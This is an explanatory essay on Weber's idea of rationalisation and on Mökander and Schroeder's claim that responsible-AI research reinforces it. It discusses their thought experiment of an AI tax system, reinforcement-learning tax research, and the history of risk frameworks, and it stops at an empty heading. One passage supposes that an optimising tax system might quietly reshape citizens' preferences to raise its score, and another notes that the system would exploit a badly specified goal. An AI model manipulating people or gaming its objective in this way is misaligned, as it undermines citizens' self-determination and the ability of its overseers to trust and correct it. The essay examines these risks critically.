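# Does research on legal, ethical and safe AI reinforce technocratic rationalisation?

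## What is rationalisation, and what does it have to do with AI?

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used the term rationalisation for a long historical process in which calculable, impersonal rules and methods replace tradition and personal authority. He traced it in business, law, government, religion and music. Sociologists and philosophers still use the idea to explain what modern institutions gain by relying on rules and numbers, and what the people who live under those institutions lose as a result.

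In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) of the Oxford Internet Institute described governments' use of AI as a continuation of Weber's process of rationalisation. They also argued that work on making AI "legal, ethical, and safe" builds on the assumptions behind rationalisation and reinforces them. This criticism is uncomfortable because the work is meant to keep AI in check. How far it holds depends partly on what Weber meant, and he is often credited with claims he did not quite make.

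### Rule by calculation

Weber used the word "rationalisation" in several ways, and he left no single definition that covers them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* groups them into growing knowledge, growing impersonality and growing control. Double-entry bookkeeping, a standard example, involves all three. A merchant who keeps such accounts knows what each venture has earned, records workers as a cost, whoever they are, and can use the figures to steer the firm. All three strands involve calculability, which means that somebody can know an outcome in advance, compare it with others and control it. Money makes much of this possible. As the American sociologist Talcott Parsons explained in his 1947 introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, a translation of part of Weber's main treatise, money gives unlike goods and services a common numerical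 denominator, so that people can plan by arithmetic.

In government, rationalisation takes the form of bureaucracy. Weber's chapter *Bureaucracy* (English edition 1968), from the posthumous treatise *Economy and Society*, lists its features: fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy with channels of appeal, written files, trained full-time officials, and general rules that officials can learn. An agency with the power to regulate a matter must lay down a general rule rather than issue a separate command for each case. Weber contrasted this with older forms of government, in which a lord handed out privileges and favours. Modern officials follow calculable rules and act "without regard for persons", and he thought the calculable rules mattered more.

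All this describes what Weber called an ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model that no real office matches. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, points out that without this method the model is reduced to a list of organisational features. Weber mentioned the picture of the judge as an automaton that takes in legal papers and fees at the top and drops out a verdict, with reasons, at the bottom. Jurists of his day angrily rejected this picture, and Weber suggested that this was perhaps because fully bureaucratic justice would come rather close to it.

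The rules rest on a belief about the world, and Weber called the spread of that belief disenchantment. He described it in the lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), part of which circulates in English as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life* (2006). Weber argued that modern people have come to believe that they could learn about the conditions of their own lives if they wished, that no mysterious forces are at work, and that one can in principle "master all things by calculation". They do not, he said, know more about those conditions than their ancestors did. Someone who rides a streetcar, for example, usually has no idea what makes it move, and does not need to know because she can count on it.

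That last phrase, which writers on AI like to quote, describes a belief that Weber was diagnosing, though it is easy to take it for his own opinion. An essay for the lecture's centenary in Ethika Politika (2017) points out that the German sentence is in the subjunctive, which German speakers use to report what others think. Mökander and Schroeder quote the phrase as an "idea" but then call machine learning perhaps the prime present instance of "that mastery", which partly blurs the difference between believing in mastery and having it. The difference matters for their argument because a critic who says that AI researchers share a belief in calculation has to show what the researchers assume, but doesn't have to show that calculation succeeds.

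### Four senses of "rational"

A person acts with instrumental rationality when they choose the most efficient and predictable means to a given end. Weber's own definition was wider and included weighing ends against one another and against side effects, but the narrower sense is used in the argument about AI. Acting with value rationality means doing something out of a conviction that it is right in itself, whatever its consequences. Weber's examples include duty, honour and a religious call.

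Formal and substantive rationality are properties of institutions. A legal system or government office is formally rational to the extent that it decides by general rules, so that people can predict its decisions. It is substantively rational to the extent that it pursues a publicly stated goal, such as a particular distribution of income. An economy can have much of the first and little of the second. Parsons's introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* explains that markets respond to what people can pay for, which may not be what they need, so a firm's accounts can be exact while the population lacks necessities.

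Suppose a woman asks a benefits office for help with her rent. The regulations exclude anyone with savings above £6,000, and she has £6,200, which she has put aside for her mother's funeral. A formally rational office would refuse her, as it would anyone with £6,200, and she could have predicted this from the regulations. A substantively rational office would decide according to the purpose of the benefit, so it would pay her if that purpose is to stop people losing their homes and a refusal would lead to her eviction.

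The claimant gets the same letter whatever the caseworker's motive for applying the savings limit. The caseworker acts with instrumental rationality if she applies it because her promotion depends on a low error rate, and with value rationality if she applies it because she believes an official has a duty to obey the law even when the result is harsh.

In Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster warned against merging the two pairs into one contrast between cold efficiency and human values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does treat them as a single contrast. Elster argued that formal rationality in law and administration consists in applying rules to cases and involves no reasoning from ends to means. Substantive rationality, he argued, involves weighing consequences, which are disregarded in value rationality. On his reading, the office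 that pays the rent is therefore not "value-rational", however humane it may be.

Elster's reading seems better, and it exposes a weakness in the argument about AI. Mökander and Schroeder define instrumental rationality as "the most calculable, efficient, predictable, and impersonal way" of reaching a policy objective. This definition combines efficiency with impersonal rule, but the benefits office shows that one can exist without the other. The savings limit is impersonal and easy to predict, but it may be a poor way of preventing homelessness. Suppose the ministry replaces it with an AI system that ranks claims so as to minimise evictions. The new system might be far more efficient and just as impersonal, but the claimant could no longer work out the outcome for herself. Both arrangements count as "rationalisation" in ordinary usage, though they give her quite different grounds for complaint.

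### What Weber thought people gained and lost

Weber saw advantages in bureaucracy. In his chapter, he ties it closely to mass democracy, because people who demand equality before the law and protection from arbitrary officials are demanding an administration that ignores who they are. Officials bound by rules must also be able to justify their decisions, whereas a lord can grant favours without giving reasons. Weber wrote that behind every official act stands a system of "rationally debatable 'reasons'", which may be a rule or a weighing of means and ends. Predictable institutions also make it easier for people to plan their lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber was ambivalent about this predictability, because he thought that calculability both expanded and restricted individual freedom.

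The losses come from the same source. Weber wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning the more completely it removes love, hatred and whatever else escapes calculation from official business. He conceded that such an apparatus makes it harder to handle a case according to its particulars. He also thought formal equality did little for people without property, who wanted justice and administration to even out their chances in life. Officials lose out too, since each is a small cog in a mechanism that he can neither start nor stop. The mechanism does not depend on any particular master either. Weber observed that an occupying army need only replace the people at the top and the offices will carry on working.

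Rationalisation also brought a loss of meaning. In the lecture, Weber took up Tolstoy's complaint that science cannot answer the only question that matters, "What shall we do and how shall we live?", and agreed that science cannot answer it. Medicine can keep a dying patient alive, but it cannot establish whether that life is worth living. In a disenchanted world, values multiply and conflict, and no science can rank them.

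Readers usually sum up this darker side as the "iron cage", Parsons's 1930 translation of a phrase from the end of Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05). Weber wrote there that the Puritans had wanted to work in a calling, whereas their descendants have no choice. Concern for worldly goods should have lain on the believer's shoulders like a light cloak, but it had become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*. A more literal translation is "shell as hard as steel". The sociologist Peter Baehr argued in 2001 that the difference matters, because a cage confines people but leaves their powers intact, while a shell suggests that capitalism has produced a new kind of person.

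The passage is also about the economic order and machine production. Mökander and Schroeder, like many others, apply the image to the rules of the state. They have some grounds for this, since Weber wrote elsewhere that bureaucracy was building the shell of a future bondage. But they do not share his gloom, and say that a state bureaucracy that works well can give people more freedom in their private lives.

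### What "technocratic" adds

Technocracy is rule by experts who treat political questions as technical ones. Rationalisation does not have to lead to it. A parliament can debate and set the savings limit, then leave the benefits office to apply it, so that the calculation serves an end that politicians chose in public. But Weber saw how power might shift to officials. Whoever formally rules, whether a people, a parliament or a monarch, faces the trained official as a "dilettante facing the expert", and in his chapter on bureaucracy he added that officials protect this advantage by keeping their knowledge secret. His remedy was to insist that experts can say which means will serve an end, but somebody else has to choose the end.

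Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher of the Frankfurt School of critical theory, thought the boundary was an illusion. In a 1964 lecture on Weber, and in *One-Dimensional Man* the same year, he argued that technical reason is never neutral between ends, because an interest in controlling nature and people has already shaped it. By this argument, the ministry in the benefits office example makes claimants into objects of control when it commissions software to detect ineligible ones, before any minister picks a threshold.

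Jürgen Habermas replied in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968), an essay he wrote for Marcuse's seventieth birthday. He accepted much of the diagnosis but thought Marcuse blamed the wrong thing. Human beings have to control nature to live, and Habermas saw no alternative science that would do this more gently. He thought the danger arises when the kind of reasoning suited to this task takes over "practical" questions, meaning questions about how to live together, which people ought to settle by talking to one another. As governments took on the job of keeping the economy stable, politics came to look like a series of technical problems, and citizens had little left to discuss. People in such a society may stop noticing the difference between technical and practical questions. For example, a technocratic ministry lets its statisticians decide not only how to verify a claimant's savings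 cheaply, which is a technical problem, but also whether savings should count against her at all, which is a practical question.

The disagreement between Marcuse and Habermas affects how one judges AI research. If Marcuse is right, a technical method for making AI safe has an interest in control built into it, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against his view. Habermas's version is easier to test, because one can check which questions a law, standard or research paper leaves open to public argument and which it closes.

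### AI, and the research on keeping it responsible

Artificial intelligence closely fits the description of instrumental rationality. Mökander and Schroeder use the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which defines an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. People supply the objectives, and the system searches for ways to achieve them.

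Machine learning fits Weber's account of bureaucracy less closely. His streetcar passenger could have asked an engineer how the streetcar worked. The engineers who train a large machine-learning model often cannot explain a particular output in terms that a claimant could dispute, so the model may lack the debatable reasons that Weber expected behind an official act. Such a system can help an office predict what claimants will do while making the office's own decisions harder for them to predict.

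Responsible-AI research is the literature on making AI lawful, fair, accountable, transparent and safe, together with the guidance that draws on it. Lawyers ask how rules on privacy, discrimination and official decisions apply to AI, and what new statutes should require. In ethics, philosophers and social scientists propose principles, and computer scientists try to turn some of them into measurements, such as whether a model errs more often against one group than another. Computer scientists, many of them now in AI companies and government institutes, also do most of the safety research. They study how systems fail, how people misuse them, and what happens when a capable system pursues a badly specified objective. This last problem is the theme of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), one of the works that Mökander and Schroeder cite as typical of the literature. The three branches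 overlap a good deal, and an audit of a hiring tool may belong to all of them.

Much of this informs guidance for organisations, such as *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) from the engineers' association IEEE and the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A risk framework sets out how an organisation should identify, assess, reduce and record possible harms. Legislators have drawn on the same ideas. The European Union's AI Act, still a draft when Mökander and Schroeder discussed it, became law in 2024, while the US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 never got through Congress. Their criticism comes from inside the field, as Mökander has himself written on AI auditing, and they expect better software practice, impact requirements and independent audits to help where an AI system simply fails to work as its makers promised.

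Others had connected computing with Weber before Mökander and Schroeder. In 2018, Muellerleile and Robertson used the term "digital Weberianism" to mean that a society run on data and algorithms shows strong traces of the old bureaucratic logic and doesn't break radically with it. Two years later, Vogl and colleagues studied how British local authorities were using AI and described an emerging "algorithmic bureaucracy". Mökander and Schroeder credit both groups with the framework their analysis builds on. They add an analysis of a single case, the optimisation of tax policy, and draw conclusions from it about the research on fairness, accountability and transparency.

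## What exactly do Mökander and Schroeder claim?

Mökander and Schroeder imagine a government that hands its tax policy to an AI system. They ask what citizens could still object to if the system did exactly what its designers intended, and they find three objections that better engineering would not remove. They then draw a conclusion about responsible-AI research from this case, but they support some steps in the argument much better than others.

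### Applying a policy and choosing one

A government can use AI to apply a policy that people have already chosen. The benefits office with the £6,000 savings limit would be doing this if its software checked each claimant's bank balance and refused anyone above the limit. Sweden's tax system comes close to this. The state holds digital records of income and wealth, and most taxpayers can file a return with one click on a phone.

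Policy optimisation means using an AI system to search for the policy that scores best on a stated goal. The benefits office would tell the system to prevent as many evictions as it can within the budget, and the system would work out whether to have a savings limit and where to set it. Mökander and Schroeder write that people currently decide on a policy and wait to see what it does. Under policy optimisation, they would decide only what outcome they want.

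Mökander and Schroeder imagine a tax system that finds the best policy and then puts it into effect. They object mostly to the first step, the optimising. They agree with Sparks and Jayaram, two defenders of automated decisions, that a machine applying settled rules can free people from the whims of officials.

### A state that learns how to tax

The thought experiment begins with a country whose citizens broadly agree that the state should reduce economic inequality. Mökander and Schroeder call this highly unlikely, and they do not recommend building the system. The assumption is still useful to them because, if citizens already agree on the aim, any remaining trouble must come from how the state pursues it.

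Mökander and Schroeder chose taxation because it is central to what states do, governments already use it to steer behaviour, and money is easy to count. Governments have so far relied on economic theory, which simplifies, and on experiments, whose results may not carry over to other places or decades. The AI system would instead use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score well while still trying others. Here it would vary the taxes of different groups, observe how people respond, and revise the policy continually, because the economy keeps changing. Since it would experiment on the same population whose taxes it sets, its results would not need to carry over from anywhere else. Mökander and Schroeder acknowledge the drawback, which is "treating the population as experimental subjects".

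Beforehand, policymakers would have to choose a goal function, a formula that gives every possible outcome a score. Mökander and Schroeder suggest building it from standard measures of inequality in income and wealth, but leave the exact formula open. Policymakers would also have to choose which policy levers the system controls. These could include what the state taxes, at what rates, and with which exemptions and credits. Mökander and Schroeder advise keeping the levers few, because the system will use them in any way that raises the score.

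The last choice is what data to use. The system would have to track how particular people and groups change their behaviour when their taxes change, so national averages would not be enough. It would need records of attitudes and conduct as well as income, and every financial transaction would have to be digital and feed into one national database, something even Sweden lacks. Privacy law would also be an obstacle, as it was in the dispute over SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud.

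### Three incomes and one score

Mökander and Schroeder give no worked figures, but a simple example, which is not theirs, shows what a goal function does. Suppose a country has three people, who earn 10, 20 and 70, and the goal is to make the Gini index as low as possible. This index is 0 when everybody has the same income and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. It equals the sum of the income gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times their total income. The gaps here are 10, 50 and 60, so the index is 120 divided by 300, or 0.40.

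| Policy | Incomes afterwards | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10, 20, 70 | 0.40 |
| 40% flat tax, shared out equally | 19.3, 25.3, 55.3 | 0.24 |
| A levy of 16 on the richest person only, split between the other two | 18, 28, 54 | 0.24 |
| 100% tax, shared out equally | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0 |
| The state destroys all income above 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |

The flat tax and the levy on one person get the same score. A citizen might see a great difference between them, since one is a general rule and the other singles somebody out, but the formula doesn't include equality before the law. The last two rows also tie, although one leaves the poorest person with more than three times her original income and the other leaves her with half of it.

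Every row of the table except the last assumes that people keep earning as before. If instead each percentage point of tax reduced everyone's earnings by 1% of their original level, a 90% tax would leave the three people with 3.1, 3.2 and 3.7. All three would be poorer than the poorest was at the start, yet the index would have improved from 0.40 to 0.04. A system that optimised only the index would set the tax as close to 100% as it could.

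Mökander and Schroeder acknowledge this problem in a footnote, where they say that the goal function would need something to stop the system from levelling everyone down, such as John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Under the same assumption about earnings, that principle would give a tax of about 29%, which leaves the poorest person with 11.9. It would not prevent the levy on one person, because somebody would have to think of that problem and add another constraint.

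### What researchers have built

Economists and computer scientists had worked on parts of this before Mökander and Schroeder. *The AI Economist* (2020) starts from the familiar problem that higher taxes can make incomes more equal but also discourage work. In a second paper with the same main title, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained simulated workers and a simulated planner together. Each worker learns how much to work under the given taxes to best balance consumption and effort over time, while the planner learns to set taxes given how the workers behave. This is hard because each side's problem changes whenever the other learns, so the workers get used to random taxes before the planner starts.

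Economists have a formula for the best tax in one very simple economy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the planner's taxes in that economy matched the formula to within statistical noise. In more complicated simulated economies, where no such formula is available, Zheng and colleagues found that the planner did better than standard tax schedules, both on total welfare and on the trade-off between equality and productivity.

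The planner's goal includes productivity, so making everybody equally poor would not serve it. But the goal is still a choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the planner's taxes perform better only under a given definition of social welfare, and only if people do not respond in a way the simulation leaves out. Emigration might be one such response. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes the work as a proof of concept and declines to endorse the learned policies for real policymaking.

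Later projects have made the simulated taxpayers more lifelike. *TaxAgent* (2025) replaces workers who follow fixed rules with language models, and *LLM Economist* (2025) gives each simulated worker an invented biography. Its stated purpose is to let researchers test and audit tax policies "before analogous algorithms are released into the wild", which suggests that its designers expect somebody to release them. All of this work takes place in simulation, whereas the system Mökander and Schroeder describe would learn from real taxpayers and change their taxes as it learned. They acknowledge this difference from the work of Zheng and colleagues.

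Mökander and Schroeder describe the economist Maximilian Kasy's work less carefully. They write that he shows how AI systems can perform experiments on taxpayers and choose policies "iteratively". But in *Optimal taxation and insurance using machine learning* (2018), Kasy used data from a health insurance experiment that the RAND Corporation had already run, and made a single calculation of the share of medical bills that patients should pay themselves.

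In Kasy's model, an insurer covers a share *t* of each bill, and *m(t)* is the average bill at that share. Raising *t* helps patients, but the insurer then pays a larger part of existing bills, and the bills grow because people use more care when it is cheaper. The best *t* is the one at which (λ − 1) · *m(t)* = *t* · *m′(t)*, where *m′(t)* is the rate at which bills grow as coverage rises and λ is the value of an extra dollar to a sick person relative to its value to the insurer. Kasy uses machine learning only to estimate *m* from the data. He found that patients should pay 18% of their bills, whereas a conventional method with the same assumptions about values gave 50%.

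The assumption about values is that λ equals 1.5. Kasy chose that number and calls it arbitrary, and no amount of data on medical bills could have supplied it. He notes in his conclusion that getting from predictions to policy requires a normative basis for judging the outcomes. This is very close to Weber's distinction between means and ends. So the research makes the thought experiment more technically plausible, but it is poor evidence that the people who do such research think calculation can settle what a society should aim for.

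### What is left to object to

Mökander and Schroeder argue that three tensions remain even if the tax system's data are accurate, it treats no group worse by mistake, and inequality falls.

One tension is that the system pursues equality to the exclusion of other values. Mökander and Schroeder draw on the political philosophers John Charvet and Isaiah Berlin, who both thought that freedom and equality can conflict in ways that no arrangement fully resolves. One could reply that the designers should add freedom to the goal function. Mökander and Schroeder partly accept this, since they expect any realistic goal function to combine several measures. But if leaving out freedom was simply a mistake in the formula, then the system did not work as intended, which conflicts with their insistence that the tensions do not depend on a badly specified goal.

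To keep the objection, Mökander and Schroeder need to say that every formula, however carefully written, favours some citizens' views over those of others who disagree. That seems true, though it is also true of a tax law that a parliament writes without a computer. They might add that some values do not belong in a sum. A citizen who thinks the state must never single out one person for a levy wants such a levy ruled out, not just penalised by a few points in the system's score. A designer can rule it out with a constraint, but only for wrongs that somebody has foreseen.

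Another tension concerns what citizens owe each other. Many people see their taxes as a contribution to society, but the system treats them as an amount to extract and calculates how much it can get from each group. Mökander and Schroeder object, following Kant, that this treats people as mere means. They also think it "overrides citizens' sense of their (non-instrumental) obligations to each other". They accept that the damage is limited to one part of life and that people can still value each other for other reasons.

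"Overrides" is partly a prediction about what taxpayers will feel, and Mökander and Schroeder's own discussion of Sweden and the United States gives some reason to doubt it. They cite research which found that people trust institutions and obey the law more readily where the rules are clear and consistently applied. In Sweden the tax rules are uniform, anyone can look up what others pay, and filing is almost automatic. Americans face a mass of exemptions and suspect that everyone else is getting a better deal. In this comparison, more rationalised taxation seems to go with a stronger sense of common obligation. Mökander and Schroeder could answer that a system which keeps changing the rules, for reasons few people can follow, would lose what makes the Swedish one acceptable. That would be a good answer, but the complaint would then be about unpredictability, which is not what people usually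 mean when they complain of too much calculation.

The remaining tension is about self-determination, and AI seems to contribute more to it than to the others. In Weber's picture, science supplies the means and people choose the ends. But the tax system's score depends on how people respond, so it scores higher if it can influence their responses, for instance by making them less inclined to resent or evade a tax. Mökander and Schroeder conclude that systems which shape citizens' preferences "de facto shape ends". In the three-person country, the richest person might object to a 40% tax this year and vote for a 60% tax in ten years. It would be hard to tell whether the system had changed her mind. The arrangement is supposed to rest on a democratic agreement about equality, but the system might eventually have helped produce that agreement.

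Politicians, advertisers and ordinary tax laws also shape preferences. The new element would be a machine that finds out which changes work by testing them on individual people, and never has to defend one in public. The thought experiment assumes that such a machine could shift people's views significantly, but how far it could do so is an empirical question, and none of the simulations described above tested this on real taxpayers.

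### Systems that fail and systems that work

Mökander and Schroeder's case against responsible-AI research depends on a distinction between two sorts of harm. The first occurs when a system fails to do what its makers promised. Their main example is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial systems for guessing gender from photographs were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The companies quickly improved their systems after seeing the results. Mökander and Schroeder infer that the fault came from careless development, not from AI as such. They put leaks of private data and badly specified objectives in the same category.

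Other harms happen because a system succeeds, and these should grow as AI gets more capable. The three tensions in the tax system are the model for these harms. Mökander and Schroeder say people have not felt them in full before because laws have been "cushioned by their inconsistent application and enforcement". Officials use discretion, and some cases escape enforcement by chance. If a machine applied every law exactly, people might realise that they had never much liked the laws themselves.

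They think the two sorts of harm need different remedies because of what they call the level of control. Audits and other forms of tighter control help when a system fails, but they might add to the problem when a system controls people too effectively. For example, if auditors find that the tax system misjudges the incomes of self-employed women, the obvious repair is to collect more data about them. This reduces the error, which benefits anyone who was paying too much, but the state also knows more about these women and can predict them better.

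To address harms of success, Mökander and Schroeder recommend debating which criteria, motives and kinds of evidence should count as legitimate in a decision. They suggest making new technology subject to democratic acceptance, but warn that the minority may experience majority rule as another impersonal force. They also think policy optimisation could help this debate because it forces people to state their ends explicitly.

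The distinction is useful but not very stable. The 90% tax that impoverishes everyone succeeds completely by the Gini index, but it is a disaster by any sensible reading of what the citizens wanted. Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether we compare the result with the written goal or with the intentions behind it. Much safety research is about this gap between goals as written and as intended, so it is odd to treat that research as if it dealt only with malfunctions.

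Mökander and Schroeder say that the tensions "cannot be simply overcome" by making AI legal, ethical and safe. Whether this is true also depends on what "ethical" means. If an ethical system is one that passes certain tests of fairness and accuracy, they are right. But if it must also respect people's autonomy, a system that experiments on citizens and remodels their preferences does not meet the ethical standard. Their argument therefore works best against a narrow, measurable idea of ethics, and they would have to show that the literature uses one.

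### From tax policy to responsible AI

Mökander and Schroeder name two assumptions that they say the drive for fair, transparent and accountable AI shares with rationalisation. The first is that science can "sweep away oppressive legal systems and economic policies" and put a rule of reason in their place. The second is that "societal processes are calculable and quantifiable".

These ideas differ greatly in strength. The idea about science is a hope for moral progress through expertise, which a researcher who measures the error rate of a hiring tool need not share. The idea about calculability more plausibly describes what such a researcher believes, but it can mean several things, and Mökander and Schroeder do not say which they mean. It could mean that some features of social life can be counted, which anyone who runs a census assumes. It could also mean that everything important about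 a decision can be counted, which is a much bolder claim, and only a belief of roughly that kind would lead somebody to think that a passed test settles the matter.

They also describe the link between the literature and rationalisation in three ways that are easily mistaken for one claim. Their mildest claim is that work on fair, transparent and accountable AI is "based on the same assumptions that fuel rationalization and bureaucratization processes". One could check this by reading the literature, but it would not prove that the work does any harm, since people can use the same assumptions for opposite ends.

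A bolder version of the claim is that the work can make things worse. Proposals for fair, transparent and accountable systems "risk exacerbating rather than alleviating the tensions", which "can also be exacerbated when the level of control is increased". To support this, one need only show a plausible way the harm could happen, preferably with a case or two where it did. One such way is an audit that leads to more data collection.

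Mökander and Schroeder's boldest claim is that research on legal, ethical and safe AI reinforces rationalisation. They write in the abstract that current scholarship and advocacy "build on and reinforce central assumptions that underpin the process of rationalization". In the conclusion they go further, saying that building fair, transparent and accountable systems "propels the disenchantment of the natural world" and imposes a "cold, impersonal logic" on social relationships. Both claims are causal, because reinforcing an assumption means making more people believe it, or believe it more firmly, and propelling disenchantment means changing how people live. Evidence for them would have to show that institutions that adopted guidance from this research came to rely more on calculation than they otherwise would have.

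### What the evidence can support

The thought experiment is good evidence for the limited point that a system can do what its makers intended and still leave citizens with something to object to. But the story includes no fairness researchers, impact assessment or audit. It shows what an optimising tax system might do, and Mökander and Schroeder rely on the shared assumptions to draw conclusions from it about the effects of responsible-AI research. If those assumptions are absent from the literature, or present only in the harmless versions, the argument does not apply to it.

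Mökander and Schroeder offer little evidence that this research rests on the assumptions they attribute to it. They name several works as examples, some in footnotes, but do not examine what those works assume. As their source for the assumptions, they cite a chapter by David Watson and Mökander, *In Defense of Sociotechnical Pragmatism* (2023). Its abstract describes two rival narratives in the debate about fairness, accountability and transparency. "Sociotechnical dogmatism" is the view that only better algorithms can cure society's imperfections, while "sociotechnical skepticism" opposes many kinds of automation on principle. Watson and Mökander reject both and argue for a middle position, which they think does more for fairness, accountability and transparency. The faith in science that Mökander and Schroeder see in the whole field looks very much like the dogmatism that the chapter ascribes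 to one side of a debate within it.

After Mökander and Schroeder's paper, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) published a longer version of the chapter as *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, which makes the difference clearer. They present dogmatism and skepticism as ideal types in Weber's sense and write that few people accept a strong version of either. Their examples of the dogmatic outlook on fairness include the toolkits that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM offer for detecting bias, but they note that the technical papers behind such toolkits usually state the tools' limits. The paper on Microsoft's toolkit, for example, states that nobody can fully remove bias from a system. Watson and colleagues suspect that most users never read that far. If they are right, belief in calculation may be stronger among the people who use the tools than among the researchers who developed them.

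Watson and colleagues also cite Mökander and Schroeder on the danger that people will lose their sense of non-instrumental obligation to one another. They associate this danger with a "techno-solutionist approach to algorithmic fairness", which is much narrower than all scholarship and advocacy for legal, ethical and safe AI. Elsewhere in the article they recommend audits, impact assessments and published documentation of how models perform. They reject the idea that putting numbers on a problem "somehow does violence to our underlying humanity", and they warn that refusing to quantify is a risky strategy for anyone who hopes to change society through policy.

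## Do AI laws, standards and risk frameworks assume that harm can be calculated?

Mökander and Schroeder say that work on responsible AI assumes that social life can be calculated. If they are right, the assumption should be easy to find in the laws, standards and frameworks that tell organisations how to handle AI. Several of these define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, which seems to call for multiplying two numbers. But hardly any of them give a figure for how much harm is too much, and one of the best known acknowledges at length that some harms are hard to measure.

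### From reactors to AI policy

Engineers estimated the chance of a nuclear reactor meltdown from the ways a reactor's parts could fail, because there had been too few meltdowns to count. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed for the US government, started from a fault such as a broken pipe and traced how the safety systems might then work or fail. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of each failure from records of pumps, valves and operators, multiplied the probabilities along each path to a meltdown, and added the results. They arrived at about one meltdown in every 20,000 years of a reactor's operation.

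A review group reported to the US nuclear regulator in 1978 that it could not tell whether this figure was too high or too low, and that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident increased interest in Rasmussen's method, because the study had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, both of which contributed to the accident. The method was useful for finding weak points, even though its headline number deserved little trust.

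Regulators of chemicals and food went through a similar change. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski describes how US agencies moved from regulating as a precaution when the science was uncertain to formal risk assessment, in which they must measure a harm before they can regulate it. The courts encouraged this. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a stricter limit on workplace benzene because the safety agency had not shown that the existing level posed a significant risk.

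Some of the resulting numbers were less scientific than they looked. To apply animal studies of carcinogens to people, regulators settled on a conversion factor of one hundred. Kaminski describes this as a policy decision expressed as a number, and uses the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term "science charade" for presenting policy choices as technical findings. Outsiders rarely contest such choices because they find them hard to spot.

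The vocabulary then spread to organisations that did not deal with reactors or poisons. In 2009, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 31000, a risk-management standard for any organisation. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. This definition covers a bank's bad loans as well as a factory's explosions, and it does not require a probability for either. In Britain, the Hampton Report of 2005 recommended that regulators concentrate their inspections where risks were greatest, and governments elsewhere copied the idea.

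*AI's Risky Business* (Budish, 2021) examined 35 prominent sets of AI principles and a few later ones. It found that nearly a third gave risk a central place, but none of them adequately explained how to define or measure it under uncertainty. A 2020 draft US government memorandum came closest to treating harm as something to be calculated. It described unacceptable harm as including harm with "expected costs greater than expected benefits", but offered no guidance on how to calculate either.

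### Why distrusted institutions count

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often use numbers because other people do not trust their judgement, rather than because they themselves believe in the numbers. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law allowed federal flood-control projects only if their benefits exceeded their costs, and the Corps at first estimated benefits fairly freely. When railways, electricity companies and rival agencies challenged its projects, it needed uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits that it could defend at hostile hearings. French state engineers also used calculations, but their secure social standing let them keep more discretion. Victorian actuaries, who calculated for a living, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace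 their judgement.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related change in *The Audit Society* (1997). As auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work itself. In a hospital, for example, such an auditor asks whether there is a procedure for recording errors, and may never look at a patient. The audit can reassure the public while providing little information about the quality of care. Power thought that some organisations produce good records and carry on as before, while in others the need for good records gradually changes the work.

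If Porter is right, a ministry might publish an error threshold for its fraud-detection software simply because critics would otherwise call its decisions arbitrary. The threshold is then weak evidence that anyone there thinks society is calculable. If Power is right, documents should contain a lot of procedure and very few numbers, as most guidance on AI does.

### Two meanings of risk

Budish, formerly of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, distinguishes two ways of assessing risk that use the same terms but have little else in common. In the quantitative approach, scientists calculate the risk and politicians then decide what to do about it. In the qualitative approach, the assessment itself involves value judgements, so it needs discussion among the people concerned as well as scientific evidence.

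He illustrates the difference with a trade dispute from the 1990s. The European Union had banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and the United States complained to the World Trade Organization. A WTO panel ruled against the ban, holding that assessing a risk is a scientific examination of data and "not a policy exercise involving social value judgments". On appeal, the Appellate Body also found the ban improper but rejected this reasoning. It said a risk assessment should cover "risk in human societies as they actually exist", including factors that no laboratory can quantify.

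Budish recommends the qualitative approach for AI because he thinks the greatest risks are human ones and the technology changes too quickly for stable measurement. This approach would include more people, give them the training and support they need to take part, and take non-numerical evidence seriously. He acknowledges that discussion is slow and that different countries will reach different answers. A government can also pass off protection of its own industries as concern for public values, as some suspected of the beef ban. He still expects strong pressure to use numbers, because programmers have to turn a word like "fair" into code and regulators want rules that programmers can follow.

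The distinction is a good test for AI law, but it combines two separate questions: whether people express the risk as a number, and who takes part in assessing it. A company can privately rate a harm as "moderate" without calculating anything, while residents can negotiate in public over how many decibels an airport may produce.

### What the EU AI Act asks companies to measure

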